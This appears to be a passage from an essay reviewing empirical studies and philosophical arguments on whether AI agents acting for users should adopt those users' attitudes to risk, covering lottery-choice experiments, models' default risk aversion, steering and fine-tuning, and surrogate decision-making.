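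Some of the disagreement is real, because the same person can take risks with catching flights but be cautious with a pension. Dohmen and colleagues asked separately about areas such as driving, health, careers and money, and found correlations of around 0.5 between them, so differences between people in one area account for only about a quarter of the variation in another. A single underlying trait still explained about 60% of the overall variation, which makes a general question about risk informative, but an agent should be hesitant to invest someone's savings based on how they drive.

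The methods may also measure different things. Suppose a man who wants to stop making wild bets on shares tells his agent to be careful. His trades and his instructions can both be accurate, the first about how he behaves and the second about how he wants to behave. Collecting more data about him would not settle which the agent should follow.

### Broad classes instead of a precise score

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not calculate a precise risk score from each user's choices about hypothetical gambles. A finely tuned model can fit random variation in a person's answers as well as the attitude behind them, and then predict badly. If a user would score 3.1 on Monday and 4.6 on Thursday, the decimal places add no useful information. Economists also disagree about which formula best describes risky choices, and different formulas seem to suit different people.

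They suggest that developers start with the general question, sort users into a few classes, and offer each class a ready-made agent. They illustrate the idea with the time an agent might allow before an international flight:

| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely risk-averse | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | More risk-averse than average | 4 hours |
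| 4–6 | Average | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | More risk-seeking than average | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extremely risk-seeking | 1 hour |

The agent would then adjust to the user's choices, but only within the same area of life. If a user in the second class kept choosing short layovers, the agent would offer more of them without moving her savings into shares.

This seems sensible for a new user about whom the agent knows little, but it is a proposal that Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test. Two users who answer 6 and 7 may have nearly the same risk attitude, yet their agents would send them to the airport an hour apart. Someone also has to decide that a 7 means two hours, since the user's answer doesn't settle that. The agent would therefore have to rely heavily on the later adjustments, which depend on how much it can learn from a few choices.

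### Showing or telling

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this directly. They recruited American adults online and analysed results from 267, after excluding six who wrote useless instructions and 23 who pasted text into theirs. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. In the second part, they faced 13 new but similar pairs.

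The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One version was given a participant's first 13 choices, and another was given only the participant's written instructions. Each predicted the participant's choices in the second part. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonus came from one randomly drawn lottery, which an agent might have chosen.

| What the prediction used | Correct | Out of 13 |
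|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% | 8.8 |
| The person's written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| A standard economic model fitted to those choices | 75% | 9.8 |

An agent given a person's past choices got about 0.4 more choices right out of 13 than one given written instructions. The difference is statistically reliable, but a user would hardly notice it. Even with all 13 choices, the agent got only about 1.2 more right than an agent that knew nothing about the person. It was right 99% of the time on the two easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, and about 70% of the time on the other eleven.

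Two of the person's earlier choices guided the agent as well as the written instructions did, if the choices came from the harder pairs. The agent learned less from easy pairs, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way. An agent that asks only two questions should therefore ask about gambles on which people disagree.

The economic model did as well as Claude, although it described each person's attitude to risk with a single number. This result does little to answer Clatterbuck and colleagues, who distrust such scores mainly because they doubt that a score from one setting will carry over to another. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict similar lottery choices in the same session, which lasted 27 minutes on average. They did not test whether someone's lottery choices predict which flights they want.

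It is hard to say how close 74% is to the best possible result, because Ellis and Huang do not report how often people would repeat their own choices. Suppose someone picks their usual favourite from each pair 85% of the time and the other lottery 15% of the time. If they answered every question twice, their answers would match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, but an agent that always picked the favourite would be right 85% of the time. So even if people repeated their own choices only about 74% of the time, a better agent could still improve on 74%.

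The experiment also uses people's later choices as the correct answers, which favours the agent that learned from choices. If the man who wants to stop betting wrote "be more careful than I am" and then kept choosing long shots, the experiment would count his instructions as inaccurate. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's statements and choices differ, it may be unclear what they truly prefer. Their results support using past choices to predict what people will do, but they don't justify disregarding what people ask for.

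When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a user's instructions and the user's history, the two pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A user who changed models could therefore get different choices from the same instructions and history.

### Attitudes that are hard to describe

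People's written instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same people's choices averaged 1,546. Claude's instructions predicted people's decisions about as well as the choices themselves did, so a risk attitude can be put into words, but most people did not do it well. They used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. GPT-5.4's instructions worked no better than people's own.

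Ellis and Huang report that Imas, Lee and Misra found in a 2025 experiment that people vary widely in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that these differences affect their agents' economic results. If so, two users with the same attitude to risk could end up with different amounts of money because one of them writes better instructions. An agent might reduce that gap by drafting a description of the user's risk attitude from a few of their choices and asking them to correct it.

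Written instructions worked worst for people whose choices followed *Allais-type patterns*, named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. When both probabilities are divided by four, giving a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, many people switch to the $40. Expected utility cannot explain the switch. If $30 is worth more to someone than 0.8 times the value of $40, then 0.25 times the value of $30 must be more than 0.2 times the value of $40.

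Each participant could show up to four such patterns, counting those in the opposite direction. A quarter showed none, 52% showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each extra pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. For someone who showed all four, these estimates imply that the agent with instructions would make about 7.9 correct predictions out of 13, and the agent with past choices about 8.8.

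Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility only has to say how much different prizes are worth to them, while someone who gives certainty extra weight has to describe that as well. They may also answer less consistently, which would make them harder to predict by any method. An agent that copies risk attitudes has to predict such patterns whether or not they are mistakes, though the distinction matters for an agent that corrects them.

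Participants also chose which of the two agents would decide for them. The agent using past choices predicted better for 46% of people, the agent using instructions did so for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, only 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users choose the method therefore gives them control but doesn't ensure a better match. A developer could instead test both methods on choices the user has already made and show the user the results.

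### When the user says nothing about risk

Many instructions do not mention risk at all. A user who asks an agent to pick a fund for her savings has left the agent to supply an attitude of its own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this default in twelve models from six developers. They described pairs of investments by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns spread, and asked each model to name the one it preferred. They then estimated how each model valued an investment, using this formula:

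V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. β measures risk aversion, and a model with a β of zero would choose based on expected return alone. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B).

That range is wide enough that two customers who gave identical instructions could get different funds because their apps ran on different models. Suppose one fund has a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, the safer fund scores 6 − 0.0031 × 136 = 5.6 and the riskier one scores 12 − 0.0031 × 1,044 = 8.8, so the customer would get the riskier fund. With Ministral's β, the scores are 4.4 and 0.1, so the customer would get the safer one.

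A model can also be more cautious than people about one gamble and bolder about another. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and 300 Americans the same two bets. In the first, each token wagered had a 35% chance of becoming three tokens, returning 1.05 tokens on average. People wagered an average of 32 of their 100 tokens, and GPT-4o wagered 12. In the second, each token had a 50% chance of becoming 2.5 tokens, returning 1.25 on average. People wagered an average of 92 of their 200 tokens, and GPT-4o wagered 123. Both wagered less than a risk-neutral player would have, but GPT-4o responded much more strongly to the better odds. Making it bolder on both bets would have brought it closer to people on the first and further from them on the second.

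AI models' default risk attitudes also vary less than people's. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), AI models and people played sellers who set the lowest price they would accept in an auction. A low minimum is the cautious choice because it makes a sale more likely. On average, the three models set lower minimums than people did, and their prices varied much less, even though the researchers had assigned each simulated seller the age, gender and field of study of a real person. Showing the models some of a person's earlier decisions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

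A default can also be unstable. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments, most of the models strongly favoured one position on the list. Among the seven models whose internal scores they could read, position never decided the choice when one investment was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that traded more return against more risk, and 42% of choices between investments that the model valued about equally. List order therefore has the most influence on the close decisions that depend on risk attitude.

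Measured risk aversion also depended on how the question was worded. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) was cautious when the question used full sentences (β = 0.0091) but nearly risk-neutral when it gave the same figures in a compact layout (β = 0.00015). Google's Gemma 4 (31B) varied much less, with β staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. A developer who measures a model's default risk attitude with one wording may learn little about how the model will behave with another.

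The models in the main test replied with a single letter, without reasoning first. Most agents now run on newer models that reason at length, and their defaults may differ. In a smaller check, Buchanan and Foster let four models explain their reasoning before choosing. Two became less cautious and two more cautious, and the effect of position grew stronger in all four.

### Making an agent follow an attitude

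One way to make an agent match a cautious user is to tell the model to be cautious. Feng and colleagues found that such instructions move models in the expected direction. But moving a model by the right amount is harder. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 2 (9B) to be 1%, 2% or 3% more risk-averse, and its probability of choosing a risky investment changed in sudden jumps.

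More worryingly, Chen and colleagues also offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth more than the other. No attitude to risk is a reason to choose the less valuable project, but as the instruction to be cautious became stronger, the model eventually switched to the less valuable one. They found that the instruction had also changed activity in the model related to other concepts, including how to evaluate projects. A user who asks for extra caution could therefore get worse decisions as well as safer ones.

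Chen and colleagues had better results when they changed the model's internal activity directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that separates this activity into features linked to particular concepts. As they gradually increased a feature for risk aversion, the model moved smoothly from the risky investment to the safe one, and it never chose the less valuable project. They tested this on one fairly small model, and the method requires access to a model's internal workings.

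Developers can also build a chosen attitude into a model by fine-tuning, which means training it further to adjust its internal weights. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 (8B). They chose a target β, used it to calculate the values of investments A and B in each training example, and set a target for the model's odds of choosing A:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = κ × (V(A) − V(B))

The constant κ sets how strongly a difference in value should affect the model's choice. If A and B are worth the same, the target is an even chance of choosing either, and as A becomes more valuable, the model should choose it more often. Training adjusted the model's weights to bring its odds closer to these targets. Additional training examples taught it to ignore the order of the options.

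Buchanan and Foster trained one version to be almost risk-neutral, with a target of 0.0001, and another to be more cautious, with a target of 0.0045. On pairs that neither version had seen in training, the measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall slightly outside when the intervals are calculated from their standard errors. These differences are too small to matter to an investor. The effect of position almost disappeared, and each training run took less than three hours.

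This is strong evidence that a developer can give a model a precise risk attitude for one kind of choice. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the attitude carried over to booking flights, or whether it persisted when the model reasoned before choosing. Fine-tuning also doesn't solve the problem of learning the user's attitude. If a developer misreads a cautious user as bold, fine-tuning could make the agent follow the wrong attitude very accurately.

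### Patients who state their values

Medical advice is a harder test than choosing between funds, because patients describe their values in ordinary words. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models' treatment recommendations in two cases from real patient notes, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort. In each case the patient either expressed no preferences or made one of twelve statements, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The statements covered six subjects, including risk. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

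All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the study's index gives 13% to 27%. Where the patient's statement clearly favoured more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the right direction, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 62.5% of the time. Among the six subjects, statements about risk moved the ratings most, by about 1.2 points.

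When patients expressed no preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. This 1.5-point gap between models is larger than the average effect of any kind of patient statement, so a patient's treatment could depend more on which model the clinic uses than on what the patient says.

These results don't show that the models should have changed their recommendations more. A patient with chest discomfort who dislikes aggressive treatment may still need urgent tests, and Basu had no independent judgment of how much each statement should change the recommendation. The study is a pilot, with only two cases and models that rated themselves, but it gives doctors a reason not to be reassured when a model mentions the patient's values. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a model's explanation of its answer was a poor guide to which concepts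 had influenced the answer. A doctor could learn more by changing the patient's statement and checking whether the recommendation changes.

Basu tested six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, which had little effect. When the model had to score each treatment against the patient's values, its recommendations moved in the right direction for five of eight statements instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. When it had to list the patient's values first, its recommendations moved slightly less than before.

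### What users expect

Users could protect themselves from a poor match by making the decisions an agent would handle badly themselves, but they need to know how it would choose. In January 2025, He and colleagues asked their 300 participants to predict GPT-4o's choices on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate answers. On the first bet, GPT-4o wagered 12 tokens and people wagered 32, but participants predicted that GPT-4o would wager 36. In all nine tasks where the comparison was possible, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

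Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. For every extra token they wagered themselves, they predicted that GPT-4o would wager about 0.4 of a token more, although it had no information about them. Frequent AI users were no more accurate than others. Newer models may choose more like the average person, but as long as a model gives everyone the same answer, cautious and bold users cannot both be right to expect it to choose as they would.

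He and colleagues argue that these errors lead people to delegate too much. Their participants never had the option of delegating, so this is a prediction from a mathematical model. Suppose an agent always makes the average person's choice, and a user's ideal choice differs from it by *d*. The user's loss from delegating is *d*², but a user who expects the agent to share a fraction *ρ* of that difference expects to lose only:

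(1 − ρ)² × d²

With ρ at 0.4, the loss a user expects from delegating is 36% of the real loss. If *d* is 10, she expects to lose 36 but actually loses 100. Suppose that studying the decision and making the ideal choice herself would take time and effort worth 50 to her. She will delegate, and end up 50 worse off than if she had decided for herself. A user with a *d* of 5 would be right to delegate, because her real loss is only 25. A much more unusual user, with a *d* of 15, would expect to lose 81 and would rightly decide for herself, because she would really have lost 225 by delegating.

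## Whether respect for a person's choices extends to their attitude to risk

He and colleagues assume in their calculation that a user loses something whenever an agent's choice differs from her ideal choice. That assumption favours copying from the start. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent harms or wrongs a person by acting on her values and beliefs but with a different attitude to risk.

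Philosophers' intuitions conflict on whether someone choosing for another person should adopt that person's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, holds that we see ourselves as bound to use the other person's risk attitude when we know it. Luc Bovens, whom Thoma quotes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than those people would choose for themselves, even if they are rational and fully informed. What people do in practice doesn't settle the matter. In a 2020 meta-analysis that Thoma cites, Polman and Wu found that people's predictions of what others would decide were largely unrelated to what they decided for those others. People chose more cautiously for others than for themselves in some settings and less cautiously in other settings.

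Bovens points out that people feel responsible for what they choose for someone else. A surrogate may say that she cannot let a disaster happen when the decision is hers. Thoma replies that if the surrogate gives weight to her own distress, she is no longer choosing purely for the patient. Perhaps the feeling of responsibility shows instead that the surrogate may choose the risk attitude. But then it is unclear why she may only be more cautious than the patient and never bolder, since she could equally say that she cannot bear to deny him his one chance of a decent life.

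### Two arguments for copying

Defenders of the deferential view usually appeal to the person's welfare or to their autonomy, meaning their authority over their own life. The welfare argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who chooses for another person should do what is in that person's interests.
2. A person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in their interests.
3. So anyone who chooses for another person should use that person's risk attitude.

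Few people would reject the first premise, at least for surrogates and advisers. The second is more controversial. It implies that, even if two patients both value every year of life equally, Treatment 1 (a certain loss of two years) is in the interests of the cautious one, while Treatment 2 (a 10% chance of losing eighteen years) is in the interests of the risk-neutral one.

Many people accept that we should respect a person's preferences when the outcomes are certain. Suppose a surgeon can save either a patient's singing voice or the full use of her left hand. If the patient sings for a living, the surgeon should save her voice. Some philosophers would say this is because getting what she wants is part of what makes her life go well, and others would say it is because she is the best judge of what makes it go well. On either view, it seems natural to ask why her wishes about risk should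 count for less.

The autonomy argument reaches the same conclusion without any claim about what is good for the person:

1. Anyone who chooses for another person should choose as that person would choose for themselves.
2. What people would choose for themselves depends partly on their risk attitude.
3. So anyone who chooses for another person should use that person's risk attitude.

Here the second premise is hard to deny, and the dispute is over the first. Buchak adopts a rule very like the first premise for cases where we know which risks someone is willing to take. She leaves open whether we must know their attitude to risk in general or in the particular choice, whether the rule covers unreasonable attitudes, and whether knowing their preferences is enough or they must have consented. Consent matters for AI agents because a trading agent may correctly infer from a customer's old trades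 that he likes long shots, although he has never agreed to let it take any for him.

Some defenders of the autonomy argument limit it. Julian Jonker, for example, allows an exception for choices that clearly go against the person's own interests. Others object that it is paternalistic for a surrogate to replace a competent adult's risk attitude, because doing so seems to treat him as unable to manage his own affairs.

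Neither argument will persuade someone who thinks surrogates may ignore a patient's values even when the results of each option are certain. Everyone else still has to decide whether the reasons for respecting what a person wants also apply to how much risk the person would take to get it. Thoma argues that this depends on what kind of attitude a risk attitude is.

### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak's theory represents a person's risk attitude separately in the calculation. It builds on another way to calculate expected utility, which starts with the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Treatment 2 guarantees 2 years of life and offers a 90% chance of 18 more, so it scores 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.2, as before.

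Buchak thinks it is up to each person how much a chance of an improvement should count. A *risk function*, r, turns the probability of an improvement into the weight that the person gives it. If the possible outcomes are o₁ to oₙ, ordered from worst to best, the *risk-weighted expected utility* of an option is:

REU(a) = u(o₁) + r(P₂) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

P₂ is the probability of getting o₂ or something better, and so on up to Pₙ. An improvement must have a weight of 1 if it is certain and 0 if it is impossible, and a more probable improvement may never have less weight than a less probable one. Buchak regards a wide range of risk functions within those limits as rational.

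A cautious patient might have the function r(p) = p², which turned Saikewicz's 40% chance of remission into a weight of 16%. It gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.81, so Treatment 2 scores 2 + 0.81 × 18 = 16.58. Treatment 1 still scores 18 because its result is certain, so it now ranks higher, even though the patient has not changed her mind about the odds or the value of a year. Much milder caution would have the same effect, since Treatment 1 scores higher for anyone who gives the 90% chance a weight below 16/18, or about 0.89.

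Buchak's own example is a choice between a dull but stable job, worth 4 units of utility, and a job at a start-up. The start-up offers a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1 unit, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Three people who agree on all these figures can still value the start-up very differently:

| Risk function | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Stable job | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
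| Cautious: r(p) = p² | 18 | 16.58 | 4 | 3.10 |
| Neutral: r(p) = p | 18 | 18.20 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Bold: r(p) = √p | 18 | 19.08 | 4 | 4.88 |

A surrogate who respects a patient's values and beliefs but not her attitude to risk keeps her utilities and probabilities in the formula and replaces her r with another one. If she is cautious and he uses r(p) = p, he gives her Treatment 2.

Buchak defends this freedom by arguing that a person's values and probabilities do not determine how to combine them. Taking an average is one method, and Buchak sees no special reason to prefer it. She suggests two ways to understand the risk function. It may express how a person balances the interests of their possible future selves, such as the one who lives for 2 years and the one who lives for 20. Or it may express how they balance prudence, which protects them if things go badly, against venturesomeness, which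 gives them more if things go well.

### Ends or means

Both descriptions leave open whether a person values caution itself or only uses it to get other things. Buchak takes the second view. In her theory, all value lies in the possible outcomes, and the risk function does not measure how much someone likes or dislikes risk itself. On this view, the cautious patient wants years of life, and caution is how she pursues them.

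Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, dispute the claim in Buchak's 2013 book that risk attitudes are neither beliefs nor desires. They agree that these attitudes are not beliefs. But Buchak describes a desire as an attitude that we try to make the world fit, and they think caution meets that description. A cautious person turns down fair bets, buys insurance and spreads her savings. She is trying to arrange the world so that she gets something tolerable however things turn out, which looks like acting on a desire.

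Stefánsson and Bradley therefore treat risk attitudes as desires about chances. If a woman values every extra dollar equally but values a half chance of $100 at less than $50, they would say that she dislikes the risk of missing out on the $100. Her attitude concerns the chance of a particular good, so it may differ for other goods. A professional gambler who cares only about his average winnings in a casino may be extremely careful about his health. Dohmen and colleagues similarly found that people's willingness to take risks in one area of life only moderately predicts their willingness in another.

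However, the evidence from behaviour is weaker than it looks, because people also work to get things they want only as means. A commuter may buy a ticket, check the timetable and run for the train without valuing trains for their own sake. Similarly, a cautious person might choose safe options only for what they could lead to. A better test is whether she would still care about the risk after learning how it turned out.

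### The lucky gamble

Thoma proposes such a test. Suppose a surrogate gives Treatment 2 to a patient who would have chosen Treatment 1, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. Did the surrogate deprive her of anything?

If she was cautious only as a means to a longer life, he took nothing she valued, because she lived two years longer than she would have under her own choice. But if she valued certainty for its own sake, he deprived her of it, even though the result was good.

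She can be deprived of something without being worse off overall. The philosopher Paul Weirich, whose view Thoma describes, treats an option's riskiness as a drawback to be weighed against its expected utility. A patient with the function r(p) = p² values Treatment 2 at 16.58 years although its average is 18.2, so in Weirich's terms its riskiness is as bad for her as losing 1.62 years. If that is true however the treatment turns out, the lucky patient ends up with the equivalent of 20 − 1.62 = 18.38 years, which is slightly better for her than the certain 18. She would be worse off despite her luck only if the riskiness were as bad for her as losing more than two years.

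The patient's feelings about the risk can influence how people answer Thoma's question. If she was awake and spent a month terrified of the 10% chance, the surrogate's choice clearly harmed her. But that terror is part of what happened to her, and it counts on both views. To isolate the risk itself, suppose she was unconscious throughout and never learned of it. Many people will then find it hard to say what she lost.

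Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), however, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, describe cases in which chances seem to matter in themselves, as well as outcomes. A driver gets home and discovers that one of his wheels was so loose that only luck prevented a terrible crash on the motorway. Standard decision theory implies that the risk no longer matters, since no crash happened. A mountaineer doesn't want to die but thinks a climb is worth little without some danger, and she would not accept a simulated climb even if it were just as exciting. A man is outraged when his father gives a watch to his sibling, even though he doesn't want it himself, but he is satisfied once his father agrees to toss a coin for it.

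The mountaineer and the brother seem to value chances in themselves. But she values a challenge and he values fair treatment, so neither is much like a patient who wants a safe operation. The driver's case is closer, because he ran a risk he would never have accepted and came to no harm. His reaction may be fear at how near he came to dying, rather than a judgment that his drive home went worse than it would have with a sound wheel.

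Stefánsson and Bradley also offer a proof. Suppose someone matches her confidence to the known odds, values any uncertain prospect at the average of what it might turn out to be worth, and doesn't care how likely a result was once she knows whether it happened. A half chance of $100 must then be worth exactly half as much to her as $100, because the chance adds nothing to the value of either result. She must therefore be risk-neutral about whatever she values. Stefánsson and Bradley think rational people need not be risk-neutral, so they conclude that it can be rational to care how likely a result was even after learning whether it happened.

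Buchak can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the assumption about averages. Her risk-weighted formula does not value a prospect at the average of its possible results, so someone who follows it can be cautious before the result is known and not care afterwards what the odds were. The proof shows that anyone who keeps the averaging and allows caution must value chances in themselves, but it doesn't establish which of the two theories describes a particular patient.

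Cibinel (2024) raises a further difficulty for the view that chances matter in themselves, in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*. Suppose you care only about how well someone's life is going, and you learn that a gamble has left him in pain. Would you rather hear that he is risk-averse and in less pain, or risk-seeking and in more? Cibinel thinks you should hope for less pain, whatever his risk attitude. But if having run a risk makes a risk-averse person worse off, some amount of extra pain for the risk-seeking person would make the two reports equally bad. The argument is not conclusive, as Cibinel grants, but it makes it harder to believe that a patient's risk attitude affects how well off she is once the result is known.

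### What becomes of the two arguments

Thoma concludes that if risk attitudes are values, both arguments for copying them are plausible. A surrogate who ought to respect a singer's concern for her voice would have the same reason to respect a patient's concern for certainty. The patient's wishes about risk would be part of what is good for her, or at least evidence of it, and overriding them would be as disrespectful as overriding any other wish.

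If risk attitudes are only means to what people want, the second premise of the welfare argument fails. A surrogate who gives the cautious patient Treatment 2 is still pursuing what she wants, more life, in a reasonable way. Nebel and Buchak accepted a version of this in 2021. They held that when people with reasonable risk attitudes would disagree about which of two gambles is better for someone, there is no fact about which is better, even given that person's own attitude. Buchak's rule that we should defer to a known attitude therefore needs other support.

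The autonomy argument might give a reason to follow a person's risk attitude, since people may be entitled to decide how others pursue their ends as well as which ends they pursue. Thoma doubts that this holds for every habit of choice. Suppose you always take the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. A friend shopping for you has no reason to follow that habit, and does not disrespect you by taking the one on the right. If a risk attitude is an arbitrary habit like this, a surrogate may ignore it.

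One reply is that caution or daring can be part of a person's character. Someone who has built her life around never putting her family at risk may regard that caution as central to who she is, whereas nobody would say the same of a preference for left-hand lettuces. The reply works for her, but not for a man who has never thought about risk and books early flights because his parents did.

In another reply, *Risk and motivation* (2019), Murray and Buchak argue that risk attitudes are best understood as intentions. A person's desires and beliefs often leave open what she should do, so she has to decide how much a bad possibility will count against a good one. She adopts a policy and follows it, much as someone might resolve never to borrow money. Murray and Buchak think most everyday decisions depend on such policies. If so, the policies are much more important than a method for choosing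 between equally good options.

Thoma is not convinced that a resolution binds anyone except the person who made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people have reason to stick to their plans because doing so is part of governing themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a surrogate, who can depart from a patient's plan and still govern himself. But some resolutions are also about what other people may do. A woman who tells her son that nobody managing the family home should ever gamble with it has made a decision about his conduct as well as her own. Buchanan and Brock's defence of substituted judgment suggests that he should follow it because doing so preserves some of her control over her life.

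Thoma's strongest counterexample is a cautious person who would like, or at least tolerate, a more daring agent. Suppose Nadia keeps all her savings in cash because she cannot bring herself to buy shares. She hires an investment manager because he will not hesitate as she does. If he copied her attitude to risk, he would leave the money in cash, which would defeat her purpose in hiring him.

Nadia's case shows that the first premise of the autonomy argument is ambiguous. She would choose cash if she had to make the trade herself, but she would want her manager to buy shares. Respect for her autonomy favours the shares, because that is what she decided when she hired him. A defender of copying can accept this and say that the manager should follow her wishes about delegation. But those wishes are about which risk attitude he should use, and he has to learn them separately from the choices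 she makes alone.

Her caution also does not seem to be a value in Stefánsson and Bradley's sense. If she valued certainty itself, she would lose it whether she or her manager made the bold trade. More likely she dreads making the trade herself, or fears the regret she would feel if she had made the choice and it went wrong, and a manager can spare her both. Her manager can follow her instructions without first deciding whether such dread is a mistake that an adviser should help her overcome.

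Most people are probably cautious partly as a means to other ends and partly because they value safety itself. Thoma notes that both attitudes could help explain people's choices, and that a surrogate might have to respect one but not the other, though they would be hard to tell apart in practice. An agent could learn a little by asking a user how she would feel if it took a risk she would have refused and the risk paid off. If she says she would be delighted, the agent has some reason to think her caution is a means to an end. If she says she would be angry, she may value safety itself, or she may object to an agent acting without permission, so the agent would need to ask why.

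### When welfare and autonomy conflict

The two arguments recommend the same thing for a single patient, but they can recommend different things when a decision affects more than one person. Cibinel imagines two people with a moderate illness. One policy will cure one of them completely and leave the other ill, with each equally likely to be cured. The other policy guarantees both a partial recovery. On a scale where illness is 0 and full health is 10, the risky policy produces either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the safe one produces (5, 5).

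Suppose both people like risk and prefer the risky policy. Respect for their autonomy favours giving it to them. Its two possible results, (10, 0) and (0, 10), are mirror images, so impartial observers should rate them as equally good. The risky policy can then be better only if (10, 0) is a better result than (5, 5). If both people are instead cautious and prefer the safe policy, the same reasoning implies that (5, 5) is the better result.

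Each result gives the same levels of welfare whichever pair is involved. Someone who judges results by welfare alone must therefore rank (10, 0) and (5, 5) the same way for both pairs, and so will override what one pair unanimously wants. This is a problem for anyone who defends copying risk attitudes on grounds of welfare alone. A doctor who gives the bold pair their gamble and the cautious pair their safe medicine must think that something besides their final health matters, such as the fact that they chose the treatment.

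### Representatives and tools

Even if risk attitudes are only means to an end, some people have a duty to follow another person's because of the role they have accepted. Thoma observes that someone who becomes another person's proxy, perhaps with specific instructions, seems to take on an obligation to follow those instructions. Dana's lawyer would break such an obligation by accepting the $60,000 settlement, even if Dana's preference for a trial were as arbitrary as a preference for left-hand lettuces.

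A representative's acts, unlike a stranger's, also count as the principal's own. The hotel chain, for example, may be able to hold Dana to a settlement that Luis, her business manager, accepted against her instructions. She therefore has a strong interest in Luis choosing as she would have chosen or told him to choose. This gives him a reason to follow her instructions first, and her usual attitude to risk where they don't cover the case. It does not require him to be cautious on behalf of a client like Nadia, who asked for the opposite.

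Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish representatives from tools. On their account, developers would set a tool's attitude to risk, or let it vary only within narrow limits, so as to produce good results. An investment fund is a familiar example of a tool. Its managers take the same risks for every customer, and nobody complains that they don't copy each customer's attitude to risk.

A tool can still leave room for customers' attitudes to risk, because those attitudes guide which tool they buy. Savers can pick a fund labelled cautious or aggressive, and the managers then owe them a fund that matches the label. This protects savers only if they can tell what they are getting. The participants studied by He and colleagues expected GPT-4o to bet much more like a person than it did, so they could easily have picked the wrong tool.

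Public bodies are not representatives in this sense, since a health ministry makes decisions that no patient could have made alone. Many of them compare treatments by *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Thoma points out that analysts often measure how people value health states under certainty and then average over the risks, which in effect treats everyone as risk neutral. This may be acceptable if patients' caution is only a means to other ends, but if they value certainty itself, the calculation leaves out something that matters to them. Officials may also have a reason to respect people's attitudes to risk without being anyone's proxy, because a liberal state should not favour one view of how to live over another.

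An AI assistant can be a tool in one task and a representative in the next. When it ranks ten flats by price and distance from work, its user can inspect the list and apply her own judgment. If she sends it to negotiate with a landlord who has another applicant waiting, it decides how long to hold out for a lower rent, and she may lose the flat because of an offer she never saw. It should therefore attend much more closely in the negotiation to how willing she is to risk losing the flat.

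## Telling a risk attitude from a mistake, and what correction does

A tenant who tells her assistant to hold out for a lower rent may be bold, or she may be wrong about the odds. Suppose she thinks another applicant has a 10% chance of taking the flat, but the real chance is 60%, and she would settle at once if she knew. An assistant that keeps bargaining copies her mistake as well as her risk attitude. Neither argument for copying supports this, because she isn't getting what she wants and wouldn't choose it if she knew the facts.

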